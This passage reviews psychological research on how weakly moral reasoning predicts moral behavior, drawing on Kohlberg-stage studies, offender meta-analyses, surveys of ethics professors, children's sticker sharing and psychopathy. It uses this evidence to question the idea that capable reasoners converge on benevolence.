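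In Sharon McNamee's 1977 experiment, each student had come for an interview about moral dilemmas when a stranger walked in, said he had taken drugs and was having a bad time, and asked the experimenter to help him. She said she couldn't and told him to come back another day. The stranger was an actor, and McNamee wanted to see whether the student would step in as he left.

The table shows these results by Kohlberg stage, along with results from a third study, in which Krebs and Kohlberg gave 100 sixth graders a chance to cheat on tests. The figures for McNamee's study are approximate.

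| Stage | Resisted cheating | Returned the questionnaire on time | Helped the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | – | – |
| 2 | 36% | about 30% | about 10% |
| 3 | 22% | about 30% | about 25% |
| 4 | 45% | over 70% | about 40% |
| 5 | 80% | 100% | about 70% |

People at Stage 5 behaved best in all three studies. The pattern is less regular at lower stages, where children at Stage 2 resisted cheating more often than children at Stage 3.

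The figures for the highest stages usually come from very few people. In a study of college students, 11 percent of those at the postconventional level cheated on an examination, against 42 percent at the conventional level. But only nine students were postconventional, so the 11 percent was one person. Kohlberg also interviewed participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience research, in which an experimenter ordered them to give another person what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. He reported that 75 percent of those at Stage 6 refused to continue, against 13 percent of those at Stage 4 or below. The top group was clearly tiny, although Fraenkel's count of six can't be right if 75 percent refused, because 75 percent of six is not a whole number.

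It is also not always obvious which behavior is the moral one. When students at Berkeley occupied the university's administration building in support of free political speech, 80 percent of the Stage 6 students in one study joined in, compared with 10 percent of those at Stages 3 and 4. According to Fraenkel, 80 percent of those at the self-interested Stage 2 also joined, so participation alone could not distinguish them from the Stage 6 students.

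The situation can also strongly affect behavior. In one of Milgram's experiments, 26 of 40 participants gave the most severe shock. When Milgram described the experiment to students and colleagues at Yale, they guessed that 1 percent of people would do this. In other versions, 70 percent defied the experimenter when they had to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate, and 90 percent defied him after seeing others refuse. Those who obeyed did not generally think they were doing right. Almost all said afterwards that it had been wrong, and many were visibly distressed at the time.

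### Judgments of responsibility

In 1984 Kohlberg and Daniel Candee offered an explanation for the gap between moral reasoning and behavior. They argued that a person who decides what is right still has to decide whether it is up to him to do it. They called this second step a judgment of responsibility and thought that people make it more reliably at higher stages.

McNamee's results fit this account well. About three-quarters of the students at Stage 3 thought they should help the stranger, but only about a quarter helped. At Stage 5, more than four-fifths thought they should, and about 70 percent helped. The two groups differed much more in whether they helped than in whether they thought they should. A student at Stage 3 or 4 could agree that the man needed help and still think that the experimenter was in charge and that he was her responsibility. Kohlberg and Candee thought that people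 at higher stages are less willing to accept such excuses. They added that people need self-control and practical skills to act on their decisions.

The account also makes sense of bystander research. In an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, two actors stole a case of beer from a store while the cashier was in the back. Customers who saw the theft alone told the cashier 65 percent of the time, but when two customers saw it, at least one told the cashier only 56 percent of the time. If each of the two had been as likely to speak up as a customer alone, at least one would have done so about 88 percent of the time. A second customer gives the first a reason to think somebody else will deal with the theft, even though the theft is just as wrong.

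Kohlberg and Candee's reply has two weaknesses. People who are asked about responsibility after failing to help may give an excuse that played no part in their decision. The account also doesn't explain why someone who accepts responsibility goes on to act, since a person can think "this is my job" and still go home. Blasi thought the missing factor was moral identity, or how central being a moral person is to someone's idea of who they are. In *Does Moral Identity Effectively Predict Moral Behavior?*, Hertz and Krettenauer (2016) combined 111 studies and found a correlation of .22 between moral identity and behavior.

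### How large the relationship is

*Moral Reasoning and Personal Behavior* (Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo, 2015) updated Blasi's review with research published up to 2013 and calculated average correlations from 151 studies spanning 71 years. Moral development correlated at a little over .20 with altruism, real-life behavior and resistance to conformity, and less strongly with honesty. Neither the participants' backgrounds nor the researchers' methods made a detectable difference to these results.

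A correlation of .20 accounts for 4 percent of the variance in behavior (.20 × .20 = .04). The other 96 percent reflects everything else, including measurement error. By Funder and Ozer's standards, this is still a medium effect. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 56 percent of people in the top half on moral reasoning would also be in the top half for good conduct, compared with 44 percent of those in the bottom half. That difference could matter a good deal across a whole society, but moral reasoning would be a poor guide to whether any particular person can be trusted.

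If reasoning capacity correlated with moral reasoning at .30, and moral reasoning with conduct at .20, the expected correlation between capacity and conduct through moral reasoning would be only .06, which would give little support to the argument that capable reasoners converge on benevolence.

Rest and colleagues cite a review with similar results, in which DIT scores were significantly related to 32 of 47 measures of helpful behavior and good professional decisions. Chance alone would produce two or three significant results out of 47, so the relationship is very probably real, although researchers are more likely to publish studies that find one.

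*Do ethics matter?*, a newer meta-analysis by Li, Yang and Tang (2026), covers voluntary helpfulness at work, such as assisting a colleague when it isn't part of the job. It includes 125 studies and 158,336 people, but only three of the studies, with 348 people, measured moral reasoning. In those three, the average correlation between moral reasoning and helpfulness was .21, or .26 after a correction for unreliable measurement. Li and colleagues included only studies in which people reported on their own behavior, so some of the 348 may have rated themselves as more helpful than they were.

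Ding and colleagues avoided that problem by giving people a chance to help. They tested how well 264 Chinese students could judge arguments for and against a course of action, then told them the study was over. The payment form asked whether they would help with another survey without pay, and for how long, up to two hours. Students with higher moral judgment scores tended to offer more time (r = .27 for men and .29 for women). The students had just written about good deeds they had witnessed, which may have made them more generous than usual. Ding and colleagues also recorded the time students offered rather than the time they gave.

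### Young offenders

The relationship looks stronger in studies of crime. *Moral reasoning in adolescent offenders* (2018) combined 72 comparisons of offenders and non-offenders aged 11 to 20 and found that offenders scored lower on moral reasoning, with a correlation of −.336. If the groups were equal in size, the average offender would score below about three-quarters of non-offenders.

These comparisons probably make moral reasoning look more important than it is for most people. They compare two very different groups, which produces larger correlations than a study of the general population would. The offenders were identified by official records, which miss young people who commit crimes without getting caught. Offenders also tend to score lower on intelligence tests, which could account for part of the difference. The influence may also run the other way, since a teenager living in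 an institution where the strong bully the weak may come to think about right and wrong in terms of punishment and deals.

Comparing offenders with one another removes some of these problems. *Moral development and recidivism* (2011) combined 19 studies of reoffending that covered 15,992 offenders. Those with more mature moral reasoning were less likely to reoffend (r = .20). Moral emotions, such as guilt and empathy, were more weakly related to reoffending (r = .11), which is some evidence for the cognitive view.

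The results depended heavily on how researchers measured moral development and reoffending. The correlation between the two was .32 when offenders reported their own crimes but only .09 in official records. Records miss many crimes, which would make any real relationship look weaker. But an offender who wants to seem reformed may give mature answers and also keep quiet about new crimes, which would make the relationship look stronger than it is.

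The correlation was .57 when offenders explained their moral reasoning in their own words and .16 when they chose from a list, as on the DIT. Perhaps reasoning that people can produce themselves influences their behavior more. But .57 is implausibly high for this field, and interviewers who know an offender's history may score the answers more harshly.

### Does better reasoning change conduct?

If moral reasoning affects behavior, improving it should improve behavior. Heynen, Hoogsteder and colleagues examined this in *Effectiveness of Moral Developmental Interventions for Youth Engaged in Delinquent Behavior* (2023), using controlled studies of programs for offenders aged 12 to 23. Participants discuss moral dilemmas in groups, and some programs also teach social skills or anger control.

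The programs improved moral judgment by 0.39 standard deviations across 11 studies, but had almost no effect on reoffending across another 11 (d = 0.03, 95 percent confidence interval −0.14 to 0.20). These results seem to show that better moral reasoning does not reduce crime.

These studies give little evidence that improving offenders' moral judgment reduces crime. Only two of them appear in both the group on judgment and the group on crime, so most of the evidence that judgment improved comes from different programs than the evidence on crime. The programs may not have improved judgment at all. In the three studies that assigned offenders to a program at random, the average gain in judgment was 0.03, compared with 0.49 in studies that formed their groups in some other way.

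A program that improves moral reasoning might still change behavior too little to detect. If the whole correlation of .20 between moral reasoning and behavior arose because reasoning changes behavior, raising moral judgment by 0.39 standard deviations would improve behavior by about 0.08 standard deviations, which is well within the confidence interval.

These studies still count against the practical advice that Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo drew from their correlations. They called promoting moral reasoning "a sound strategy" for overcoming immorality, but there is no good evidence that it works for the young people whose behavior most needs to change. Heynen and colleagues suggest that many of them first need help with trauma or poor impulse control. Some already know that what they do is wrong, but justify it or blame somebody else.

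### Ethics professors

Schwitzgebel has spent years investigating whether people who study ethics for a living behave any better than other academics. In an early study of missing library books, he found that contemporary ethics books of the kind that mainly professors and advanced students borrow were about 50 percent more likely to be missing than comparable books in other areas of philosophy.

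In 2014 Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust published a survey of nearly 600 American professors, about a third of them ethicists and the rest other philosophers or professors in other fields. They asked the professors about voting, giving to charity, donating blood and keeping in touch with their mothers, among other things. They also checked some of the behavior themselves, for example by comparing answers about voting with public records and by sending emails that appeared to come from students to see who replied. On the whole, ethicists behaved no better than the others.

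The gap between stated views and behavior was clearest for eating meat. Sixty percent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45 percent of the other philosophers and 19 percent of professors in other fields. But when Schwitzgebel and Rust asked respondents about their last evening meal, 37 percent of the ethicists and 45 percent of the professors outside philosophy reported eating such meat, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

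In a study published in 2019, Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They also found that ethicists behaved no better on the great majority of issues. The exception was eating meat, which the German-speaking ethicists judged more harshly than their colleagues did and reported doing less. The same moral view can therefore go with different behavior in different places. Perhaps it was easier to be a vegetarian in Germany, or attitudes had changed between the surveys.

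### An ethics class that changed what students ate

Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) tested whether moral argument can change behavior. They randomly assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses to two groups. One group read an article arguing for vegetarianism, discussed it in a 50-minute class, and could also watch a short video. The other did the same with material on giving to charity. The researchers then checked the receipts of students who bought food on campus with their student cards, rather than rely on students' own accounts of what they ate.

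Among the students who had studied meat, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent, while among the others it stayed at 52 percent. In the first group, 43 percent agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the others.

The video might have changed what students bought by disgusting them, without any help from the argument. In a follow-up, only half the students who studied meat ethics saw a film showing factory farms. Those who only read and discussed the argument became just as likely as those who also saw the film to think factory-farmed meat unethical. Meat purchases fell again among the students who studied meat ethics, possibly by more among those who saw the film. This is some of the best evidence for the third link, because it comes from a controlled experiment that tracked real purchases. But most students went on buying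 meat, and we can't tell from the receipts whether those who bought less cared about animals or just found meat less appealing.

### Why ethicists can know more and behave the same

A correlation of .20 between moral reasoning and behavior would produce hardly any difference between ethicists and other professors, so finding no difference doesn't rule it out. Other professors are also highly educated, and more educated people tend to score higher on the DIT. If ethicists score half a standard deviation higher than their colleagues, a correlation of .20 would predict that they behave better by a tenth of a standard deviation. Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that, and Schwitzgebel and Rust had about 200 ethicists.

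The studies that find a relationship also cover a much wider range of people, from teenagers in custody to graduate students. Much of the correlation may come from the lower end, where some people think mainly about what they can get away with. Learning to consider rules and other people's expectations might improve their behavior a good deal, while learning another argument about duty might barely change a professor's. If so, the overall correlation would overstate the benefit of additional moral sophistication for agents who already reason well, such as a highly capable machine. The high rates of good behavior at Stage 5 suggest the opposite, but too few people reached that stage for this evidence to be conclusive.

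Most of the students in the meat experiment were probably new to the argument, whereas ethicists have known it for years and have already made any changes they were going to make. Schwitzgebel has also suggested that most people aim to be about as good as those around them. An ethicist who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong may conclude that everybody, herself included, behaves worse than she had thought, and feel no need to do better than her colleagues. On this view, a community could improve if its members changed together, even though arguments move few people who have to act alone.

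### Arguing for a misdeed

People can also use moral reasoning to excuse what they have done or would like to do. Li and colleagues found that people who habitually make such excuses report being less helpful at work (r = −.30, from six studies with 2,982 people). But the correlation doesn't show whether the excuses make people less helpful or only come afterward.

In *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior*, Mulder and van Dijk (2020) tested this by asking people to write the excuses. In their first experiment, 373 participants imagined sharing a meal on a business trip to China. The bill was €40, and each participant had paid €10 of it. Some imagined claiming €10 from their employer, and others the full €40. They then wrote the most convincing case they could, whatever their own view, either that claiming the full amount was acceptable or that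 it was not. Afterward, they imagined a similar meal in Jordan and rated how inclined they would be to claim everyone's share. On a seven-point scale, those who had defended the false claim were about a point more inclined to make one than those who had argued against it.

In the second experiment, 150 students read about a cashier who gave them €5 too much change. Those who argued for keeping it were later more willing to keep €10 that a greengrocer had handed over by mistake.

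The third experiment tested actual lying. Each of 109 business students advised a partner which of ten options would earn the partner the most. The options divided €50 between the two in different ways, and only the student could see how. Eighty-five percent of the students lied to get more for themselves. They then wrote a case for or against lying and played again with a new partner. Overall, students who had defended lying did not go on to lie more than those who had argued against it. Defending lying appeared to increase it among students with a weak moral identity, but the result fell just short of statistical significance.

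The effect was therefore clear when people imagined cheating and doubtful when they could cheat for money. Everyone also had to argue one side or the other, so without a comparison group that wrote nothing, the first two results could mean either that defending a misdeed makes people worse or that criticizing it makes them better.

In the first experiment, writing a defense made people more inclined to cheat whether they had first imagined cheating or being honest. So the arguments did more than ease guilt, and seem to have changed what people were willing to do next, much as the argument for vegetarianism did. People act on moral arguments to some extent, but they can act on bad ones too, and outside a laboratory they choose which ones to think about. Someone who wants the €40 will probably look for reasons to claim it, and Perkins's research suggests that a clever person would find more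 of them. Mulder and van Dijk did not measure how well their participants reasoned, so their experiments can't show whether better reasoners talk themselves into more cheating.

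## Where the motive to act morally comes from

James Rest, who developed the DIT, never expected moral judgment to predict conduct by itself. In the 1980s he argued that a moral act depends on four things, and that a person can be good at any one of them and poor at the others. People have to notice that what they do will affect somebody (moral sensitivity), work out what would be right (moral judgment), want to do it more than they want whatever they would have to give up (moral motivation), and have the courage, persistence and skill to carry it through (moral character).

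The DIT measures only judgment, so someone with an excellent score can still fail at the other three components. For example, a manager with such a score may not notice that his jokes humiliate a new colleague. If he does notice, he may agree that he ought to apologize but care more about not looking weak. And if he decides to apologize, he may lose his nerve and not do it.

When someone doesn't help, it can be hard for an observer to tell whether they missed the need or saw it and put something else first. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 seminary students, one at a time, to give a short talk in another building. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students with time to spare, 63 percent offered help, compared with 10 percent of those who thought they were late. Whether the talk was about the parable of the Good Samaritan made no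 significant difference. From what the students said afterwards, Darley and Batson concluded that some of those in a hurry had not seen the scene as calling for a decision, while others knew the man might need help but kept going because somebody was waiting for them.

Rest's scheme shows where motivation fits in but not where it comes from. Studies of young children help explain its origin, because children seem to learn what is right some years before they are willing to give anything up for it.

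### Knowing the rule and keeping the stickers

If you tell four-year-olds about a child who steals another child's candy, they will say that stealing is wrong. Many will also say that the thief feels good because he has the candy. By about the age of eight, most children expect him to feel bad about what he did. Psychologists call the younger children's answer the "happy victimizer" pattern. Beißert and Hasselhorn adopt the interpretation that children first learn which rules are valid and only later develop moral motivation, partly by coming to feel guilt and sympathy when someone breaks those rules. They expected brighter children to be further along in this second step, but found correlations near zero.

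The happy victimizer stories measure motivation only indirectly. A child who says that the thief feels good may be right about how thieves feel and still be unwilling to steal. Giving children something they want and seeing what they do with it is more informative.

Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, did this with visitors to a science museum in Boston. Each child received four scented stickers in a favorite color. Some could put any number of the stickers in an envelope for a child they would never meet. Others said how many they *should* share, or guessed how many an earlier child had shared with them. In a second study, a new group predicted how many they *would* share. The table gives the average number of stickers, out of four.

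| Age | Should share | Would share | Did share | Guessed another child had shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 1.76 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 2.82 |
| 5–6 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 1.15 | 2.20 |
| 7–8 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 1.71 | 2.25 |

Children of every age thought they should share about half of their four stickers, but only the oldest came close to doing it. The youngest said that they themselves should share, so they were not holding themselves to a lower standard than other children. They also did not expect other children to be selfish, since they guessed that the other child had given away nearly three of the four stickers.

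Weak self-control doesn't explain the gap well either. A child who means to share but gives in to temptation should predict that she will share equally, but the younger children predicted that they wouldn't. Smith and colleagues also tested self-control by asking children to say "night" when they saw a picture of the sun and "day" when they saw the moon. Children who did better shared slightly more (r = .26), but only because they were older. The researchers point out that a child could keep all the stickers by doing nothing, so self-control might matter more when children have to stop themselves from grabbing.

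Smith and colleagues conclude that children know the norm all along and give it more weight as they get older. When they explained their choices, only 20 percent of the youngest children who gave a clear reason mentioned fairness or kindness, compared with 81 percent of the oldest. In a statistical analysis, these reasons fully accounted for the link between age and sharing. However, the children gave their reasons after they had chosen, which weakens this evidence because the reasons may only restate the choice. A child who has just kept four stickers, for example, will naturally say that she wanted them. The samples were also small, with only 11 children aged three or four making a real choice.

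Still, the main result is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowing what is right gives a person the motive to do it. The youngest children could state the rule, apply it to themselves and predict that they would break it. They changed over the next four years without learning a new rule.

Adults don't always do what they think is fair. In 1997 Batson and his colleagues asked students to assign two tasks, one to themselves and one to another student. One task was interesting and came with a chance of a prize, and the other was dull. The researchers provided a coin and mentioned that most people thought flipping it was the fairest way to choose. About half the students flipped it, and around 90 percent of those still gave themselves the better task, which would almost never happen if they had all followed the result.

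### Helping before arguing

Very young children help other people when helping requires little of them. In a 2006 study by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, an adult tried and failed to reach a clothespin he had dropped, or to put magazines into a closed cabinet while his hands were full. Nearly all of the 18-month-olds helped at least once, usually within seconds and without a reward. They rarely picked up a clothespin that the adult had thrown down on purpose, so they were responding to what he wanted. Three young chimpanzees also handed over things that a familiar person was reaching for.

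Neither toddlers nor chimpanzees can discuss fairness, so this kind of helping doesn't depend on moral argument. The toddlers may not be acting out of benevolence, however, because they enjoy joining in with whatever adults are doing. In a 2012 study, Robert Hepach and colleagues measured the size of two-year-olds' pupils, which widen when a person is aroused or concerned. The children relaxed when the adult got help, whether they gave it or watched someone else give it. This suggests they wanted the adult to be all right and weren't only trying to join in.

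But toddlers help much less often when they have to give something up. Margarita Svetlova and her colleagues found in 2010 that 18- and 30-month-olds would fetch an adult something of hers, such as a blanket when she was cold, but were reluctant to give her something of their own. Toddlers seem to start with some goodwill, but not enough to outweigh most of what they want for themselves.

Researchers once thought they had found signs of moral evaluation much earlier. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies of 6 and 10 months a wooden shape with eyes that struggled to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it back down. When the babies could reach for either character, 26 of 28 chose the helper. Many readers took this as evidence that humans are born with the beginnings of a moral sense.

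Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success, so laboratories ran a joint test through a network called ManyBabies, filing their plan in advance. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* reports that they tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old in 37 laboratories on five continents and had usable data from 567. Only 49.34 percent preferred the helper, almost exactly what chance would produce. In a comparison version, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, about 56 percent preferred the one that pushed it up, which was also not reliably different from chance.

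The original finding can no longer support the claim that babies favor helpers in their first year. The new study included enough infants to rule out a preference anywhere near 26 to 2, though babies might have a slight preference, or might develop one later. Other experiments showed babies one character hitting another or dividing things unfairly, and reported preferences for victims and fair dividers, but no study this large has checked those results. The evidence for early goodwill therefore starts at around 18 months. Children that age have already been looked after, praised and corrected for a year and a half, but they are still too young for any reasoning that Kohlberg could have scored.

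### Psychopathy as a test case

If reasoning supplied the motive to act morally, every adult who reasons normally would have that motive to some degree. Psychopaths are the usual counterexample. Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, a lack of guilt and empathy, superficial charm, and impulsive and often criminal behavior. In prisons, clinicians diagnose it by scoring interviews and official records against a checklist that the psychologist Robert Hare developed. Wonderly writes in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* that psychopaths typically score average or above on intelligence tests, and that many use reasoning skillfully to manipulate people.

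*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared 14 psychopaths and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital with 35 men who had no convictions. The men read 21 dilemmas, most of which involved harming one person to help others, and said whether they would take the action described. All three groups were more willing to cause harm from a distance, such as by flipping a switch, than with their own hands. Psychopaths did not differ significantly from the others in how often they said yes. They also scored close to the others on a questionnaire about the importance of moral rules such as keeping promises and not stealing. During a stressful task, however, levels of the hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths.

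The evidence does not fully support the title. Fourteen men are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and psychopaths endorsed the harmful act 20 to 40 percent more often in four of the 11 dilemmas where it would benefit other people. Cima and colleagues inferred that psychopaths "don't care" from the men's crimes and flat emotional responses, without directly measuring how much they cared about being moral. The psychopaths were also not highly intelligent, with an average IQ of about 82 among the seven whose scores the researchers had.

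Other researchers had concluded that psychopaths don't properly understand morality. In the 1990s James Blair gave psychopaths a version of Turiel's test of whether people distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Unlike other adults, they tended to treat a breach of convention, such as wearing pajamas to a restaurant, much like a moral wrong, such as hitting the waiter, and they rated nearly everything as seriously wrong. But they were prisoners, and those who hoped for release had a reason to condemn everything, whatever they thought.

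Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove that incentive. They told 109 offenders that half of the acts on a list were morally wrong and half merely broke a convention, so condemning everything would no longer work. Offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, but their IQs and some individual parts of the psychopathy score did.

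The philosopher Neil Levy replied in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014) that the new instructions made the test easier. Someone who knows that half the acts belong in each group can work out many of the answers from how other people use the word "moral". Levy notes that intelligence explained 54 percent of the variance in the offenders' answers, and that those who scored high on the emotional features of psychopathy did worse. If he is right, a clever person can learn to label acts correctly without the concern that normally lies behind the labels, so good answers to moral questions would be poor evidence of good motives.

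Across all the research, psychopaths' moral judgment looks slightly unusual. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies of 4,376 people. Psychopathy correlated at .16 with unusual choices in dilemmas about sacrificing one person for several, and at .10 with poorer moral reasoning on tests such as the Defining Issues Test. The studies of moral reasoning disagreed. In one, psychopaths gave more weight to self-interest and less to human rights, while in another, from 1977, they scored higher than other people. If a correlation of .10 is right, and both traits follow a bell curve, about 53 percent of people with above-average psychopathy would have below-average moral reasoning. That difference is far too small to explain how badly some psychopaths behave.

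However, the contrast between good judgment and bad conduct partly results from how clinicians make the diagnosis. A criminal history raises a person's score on Hare's checklist, so people who understand morality and behave well are less likely to receive the diagnosis.

Some studies avoid this problem by measuring psychopathic traits in the general population. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy and colleagues (2013) gave dilemmas to French university students. Students with more of these traits found sacrificing one person to save several about as acceptable as other students did, but were more likely to say they would do it. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021), people with more psychopathic traits also find moral conflicts less unpleasant. Both findings fit the view that people with these traits know what is right but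 feel less motivated to do it.

Other results suggest that their judgment differs too. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes an online study in which some American participants said whether they found an act acceptable and others said whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ both in their personal standards and in their understanding of society's. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) argues that the usual dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without feeling anything. When the researchers asked about causing other people distress, psychopathic traits did affect the answers.

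Evidence suggests that people can make nearly normal moral judgments while having much less concern than normal for the people those judgments are meant to protect. The popular picture of a person with perfect moral knowledge and no conscience exaggerates both the knowledge and the lack of concern.

### A failure of empathy or of reason?

Most researchers trace psychopaths' lack of moral concern to a lack of empathy. Kennett (2002), in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, objects that autistic people are also said to lack empathy, yet don't seem to share psychopaths' indifference to morality. Many have firm moral convictions and take great care to treat others fairly. If people can have little empathy and still be moral, psychopaths must lack something else. Kennett thinks they lack a Kantian motive, the concern to act on good reasons because they are good reasons, whoever they favor. On this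 view, psychopaths have a fault in practical reason, the ability to decide what to do based on reasons.

In *Moral unreason*, Maibom (2005) also argues that psychopaths' practical reason is impaired. They are bad at looking after their own interests as well as other people's. In a card game that Joseph Newman and colleagues used in 1987, prisoners won money at first, but the chance of losing rose steadily. Psychopaths kept playing long after the other prisoners had stopped, and lost more money. When the game made them wait a few seconds and look at their results before each card, they did about as well as the others.

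Kennett's argument depends on autistic people and psychopaths lacking the same kind of empathy, and they probably don't. Autistic people may have trouble working out what someone else is feeling, but are often upset to learn that the person is suffering. Psychopaths can be very good at recognizing what others feel without being moved by it. If "empathy" means being moved by another person's distress, the comparison doesn't show that people can be moral without it.

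Even if Kennett is right that psychopaths lack a *concern* for reasons, that concern is a motive, and nothing in this research suggests that it grows with intelligence. If psychopaths were callous because they reason badly, that would support the convergence claim, since better reasoners would then tend to care more. The card game does point to a problem that better thinking might fix, but a psychopath who learned to stop and look at his results would mainly become better at getting what he wanted.

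### Seeing oneself as a moral person

Blasi thought that moral identity supplied the missing motive. If a woman sees honesty as central to who she is, lying would feel like betraying herself, so she has a reason of her own to tell the truth. A 1992 study by Anne Colby and William Damon gives the idea some support. They interviewed 23 Americans known for exceptional moral commitment, such as people who had spent decades working with the poor. The interviewees' reasoning ranged from Stage 3 to Stage 5 on Kohlberg's scale, so many were no more advanced than an ordinary adult. Most saw little difference between what was right and what they wanted to do, and did not think of their work as a sacrifice. But Colby and Damon had no comparison group, and people who have given decades to a cause may describe themselves this way because of what they did.

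In larger samples, moral identity predicts moral behavior only modestly. Hertz and Krettenauer found an average correlation of .22, which was about the same for helping others, avoiding harm and behaving ethically. The correlation was higher in studies that relied entirely on self-reports, and lowest in studies that measured moral identity indirectly or briefly reminded people of it to see whether they would behave better. The low correlation in the reminder studies is a reason to doubt that moral identity causes much of the good behavior, although a short reminder may be too weak to test this fairly.

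Hertz and Krettenauer concluded that moral identity predicts moral action no better than other psychological traits do. It predicts action about as well as moral reasoning does, although it was supposed to be a better predictor.

Crone and Levy (2018), in *Are Free Will Believers Nicer People?*, offer a check on these figures because they recorded what people did with money. In four online studies, 921 Americans divided money between themselves and a charity. In three of the studies, participants also reported the roll of a die that nobody else could see, knowing which numbers would earn them the most. Those who said moral traits such as being caring and fair mattered to their sense of themselves gave a little more (r = .17) and appeared to cheat a little less (r = −.16). Those who said they displayed these traits, for instance through their clothes, were barely more generous than others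 (r = .09). The stakes were very low, with payments of a few cents or a small chance of winning more.

A strong moral identity also doesn't guarantee benevolence. The usual questionnaire measures how much traits such as "caring" and "compassionate" matter to people. But a man who thinks a good person never forgives an insult to his family could be just as committed to that ideal, and his commitment would make him more dangerous.

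### Empathy and upbringing

People who feel for someone in trouble will sometimes accept real hardship to help. In 1981 Batson and his colleagues had 44 women watch an actress, introduced as a student called Elaine, appear to receive painful electric shocks. The experimenters then asked each woman whether she would take Elaine's place. To increase their empathy, the experimenters had told some of the women that Elaine's values were much like their own. Some women would have to watch the rest of the shocks if they refused, while others could leave.

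The option to leave was meant to separate wanting to help Elaine from wanting to stop feeling upset, since anyone who only wanted to stop feeling upset could walk out. Among women who could leave, 91 percent of those who thought Elaine was like them offered to take the shocks for her, compared with 18 percent of those who thought she was unlike them. Each group had only 11 women, and some critics argue that people who see another person as similar are partly helping themselves. But the result is what we would expect if empathy makes people want the other person to be better off.

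Empathy is a poor guide to who needs help most. In a 1995 experiment, Batson's group told students about Sheri, a seriously ill girl on a waiting list for treatment. Of the students who had tried to imagine how she felt, 73 percent chose to move her ahead of children with greater need, compared with 33 percent of those who had tried to stay objective. Reasoning can correct this favoritism, but only if the person reasoning has some concern for the other children.

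Parents can strengthen that concern, for example through what the psychologist Martin Hoffman called *induction*. When a child has pushed someone, the parent points out the effect on the other person ("she's crying because you pushed her") instead of just punishing the child. Hoffman thought this works because the child can see the distress, already feels some of it, and now connects it with her own act. In a 1996 study of 12- to 14-year-olds, Julia Krevans and John Gibbs found that children whose parents used more induction were more empathic, and that more empathic children were more helpful. Parents may also find it easier to reason with a kind child, so the influence could run in both directions.

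The kind of parenting that helps a child develop a conscience depends on her temperament. Grazyna Kochanska found in 1997 that timid toddlers developed a stronger conscience when their mothers used gentle discipline. A little anxiety seems to make such a child pay attention, whereas a lot only frightens her. For bold toddlers, the style of discipline made little difference. A secure attachment, in which a child trusts a parent to comfort and protect her, predicted a stronger conscience in them, perhaps because a child who isn't afraid of being told off may still want to please someone she loves.

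Parents influence their children through genes as well as treatment, which makes all these findings hard to interpret. Adoption studies can separate the two. In 2016 Luke Hyde and colleagues reported on 561 children adopted soon after birth. Those whose biological mothers had a history of severe antisocial behavior showed more callous behavior by 27 months, though they had had little or no contact with them. Toddlers were less callous if their adoptive mothers often praised and encouraged them, and with enough encouragement the inherited risk no longer showed. Concern for others therefore seems to depend on both temperament and care, neither of which is a form of reasoning. The children were only two, so the study can't show whether the effect lasts into adulthood.

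### Norms that people learn from one another

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes gives other people an even larger role. As Fair and Fasko describe her work, humans inherit only a "starter kit" for thinking. It consists of an unusually sociable temperament, a tendency from birth to attend to faces and voices, and very powerful general abilities to learn, remember and control what one does. Children use this kit to develop more specialized ways of thinking from what they learn from others. Heyes calls these "cognitive gadgets" because people made them and pass them on. She includes normative thinking, which is thinking in terms of what one should and shouldn't do.

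Research on sharing gives this view some support. In 2013 Bailey House and colleagues reported on how children from six societies, from Los Angeles to forager communities in central Africa, chose whether to share when it meant giving something up. The youngest children behaved much alike everywhere. Differences between the societies appeared in middle childhood, when children began to behave more like the adults around them. The children in Boston started to share their stickers equally at roughly the same age, so what looks like moral growth may partly be learning to do what one's community does.

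Like mindware, gadgets can be missing or faulty, and Fair and Fasko call the faulty ones "malware". They retell John Gibbs's story of Mac, a young man in a juvenile corrections center who swore at a staff member when she tried to inspect his bag. It held irreplaceable photographs of his grandmother, and he was sure the staff member would take them. The other young men in his discussion group sympathized, but pointed out that she was only checking for contraband and had given him no reason to expect the worst. Mac hadn't noticed he was assuming the worst. He cared deeply about his grandmother and could defend what he had done, but he had learned to see other people's actions as threats.

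Heyes's theory explains how people come to feel bound by norms, whatever those norms are. The same inherited ability to learn would probably lead a child who grows up among people who share food to feel that she ought to share it, and a child who grows up among people who avenge insults to feel that he ought to avenge them.

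## Intelligence and conduct measured directly

Researchers can check whether more intelligent people behave better without settling where the moral motive comes from. The Nordic countries have the best data. For decades, nearly every young man there took an intelligence test for military service, and the same governments kept records of who committed crimes.

### Intelligence and crime

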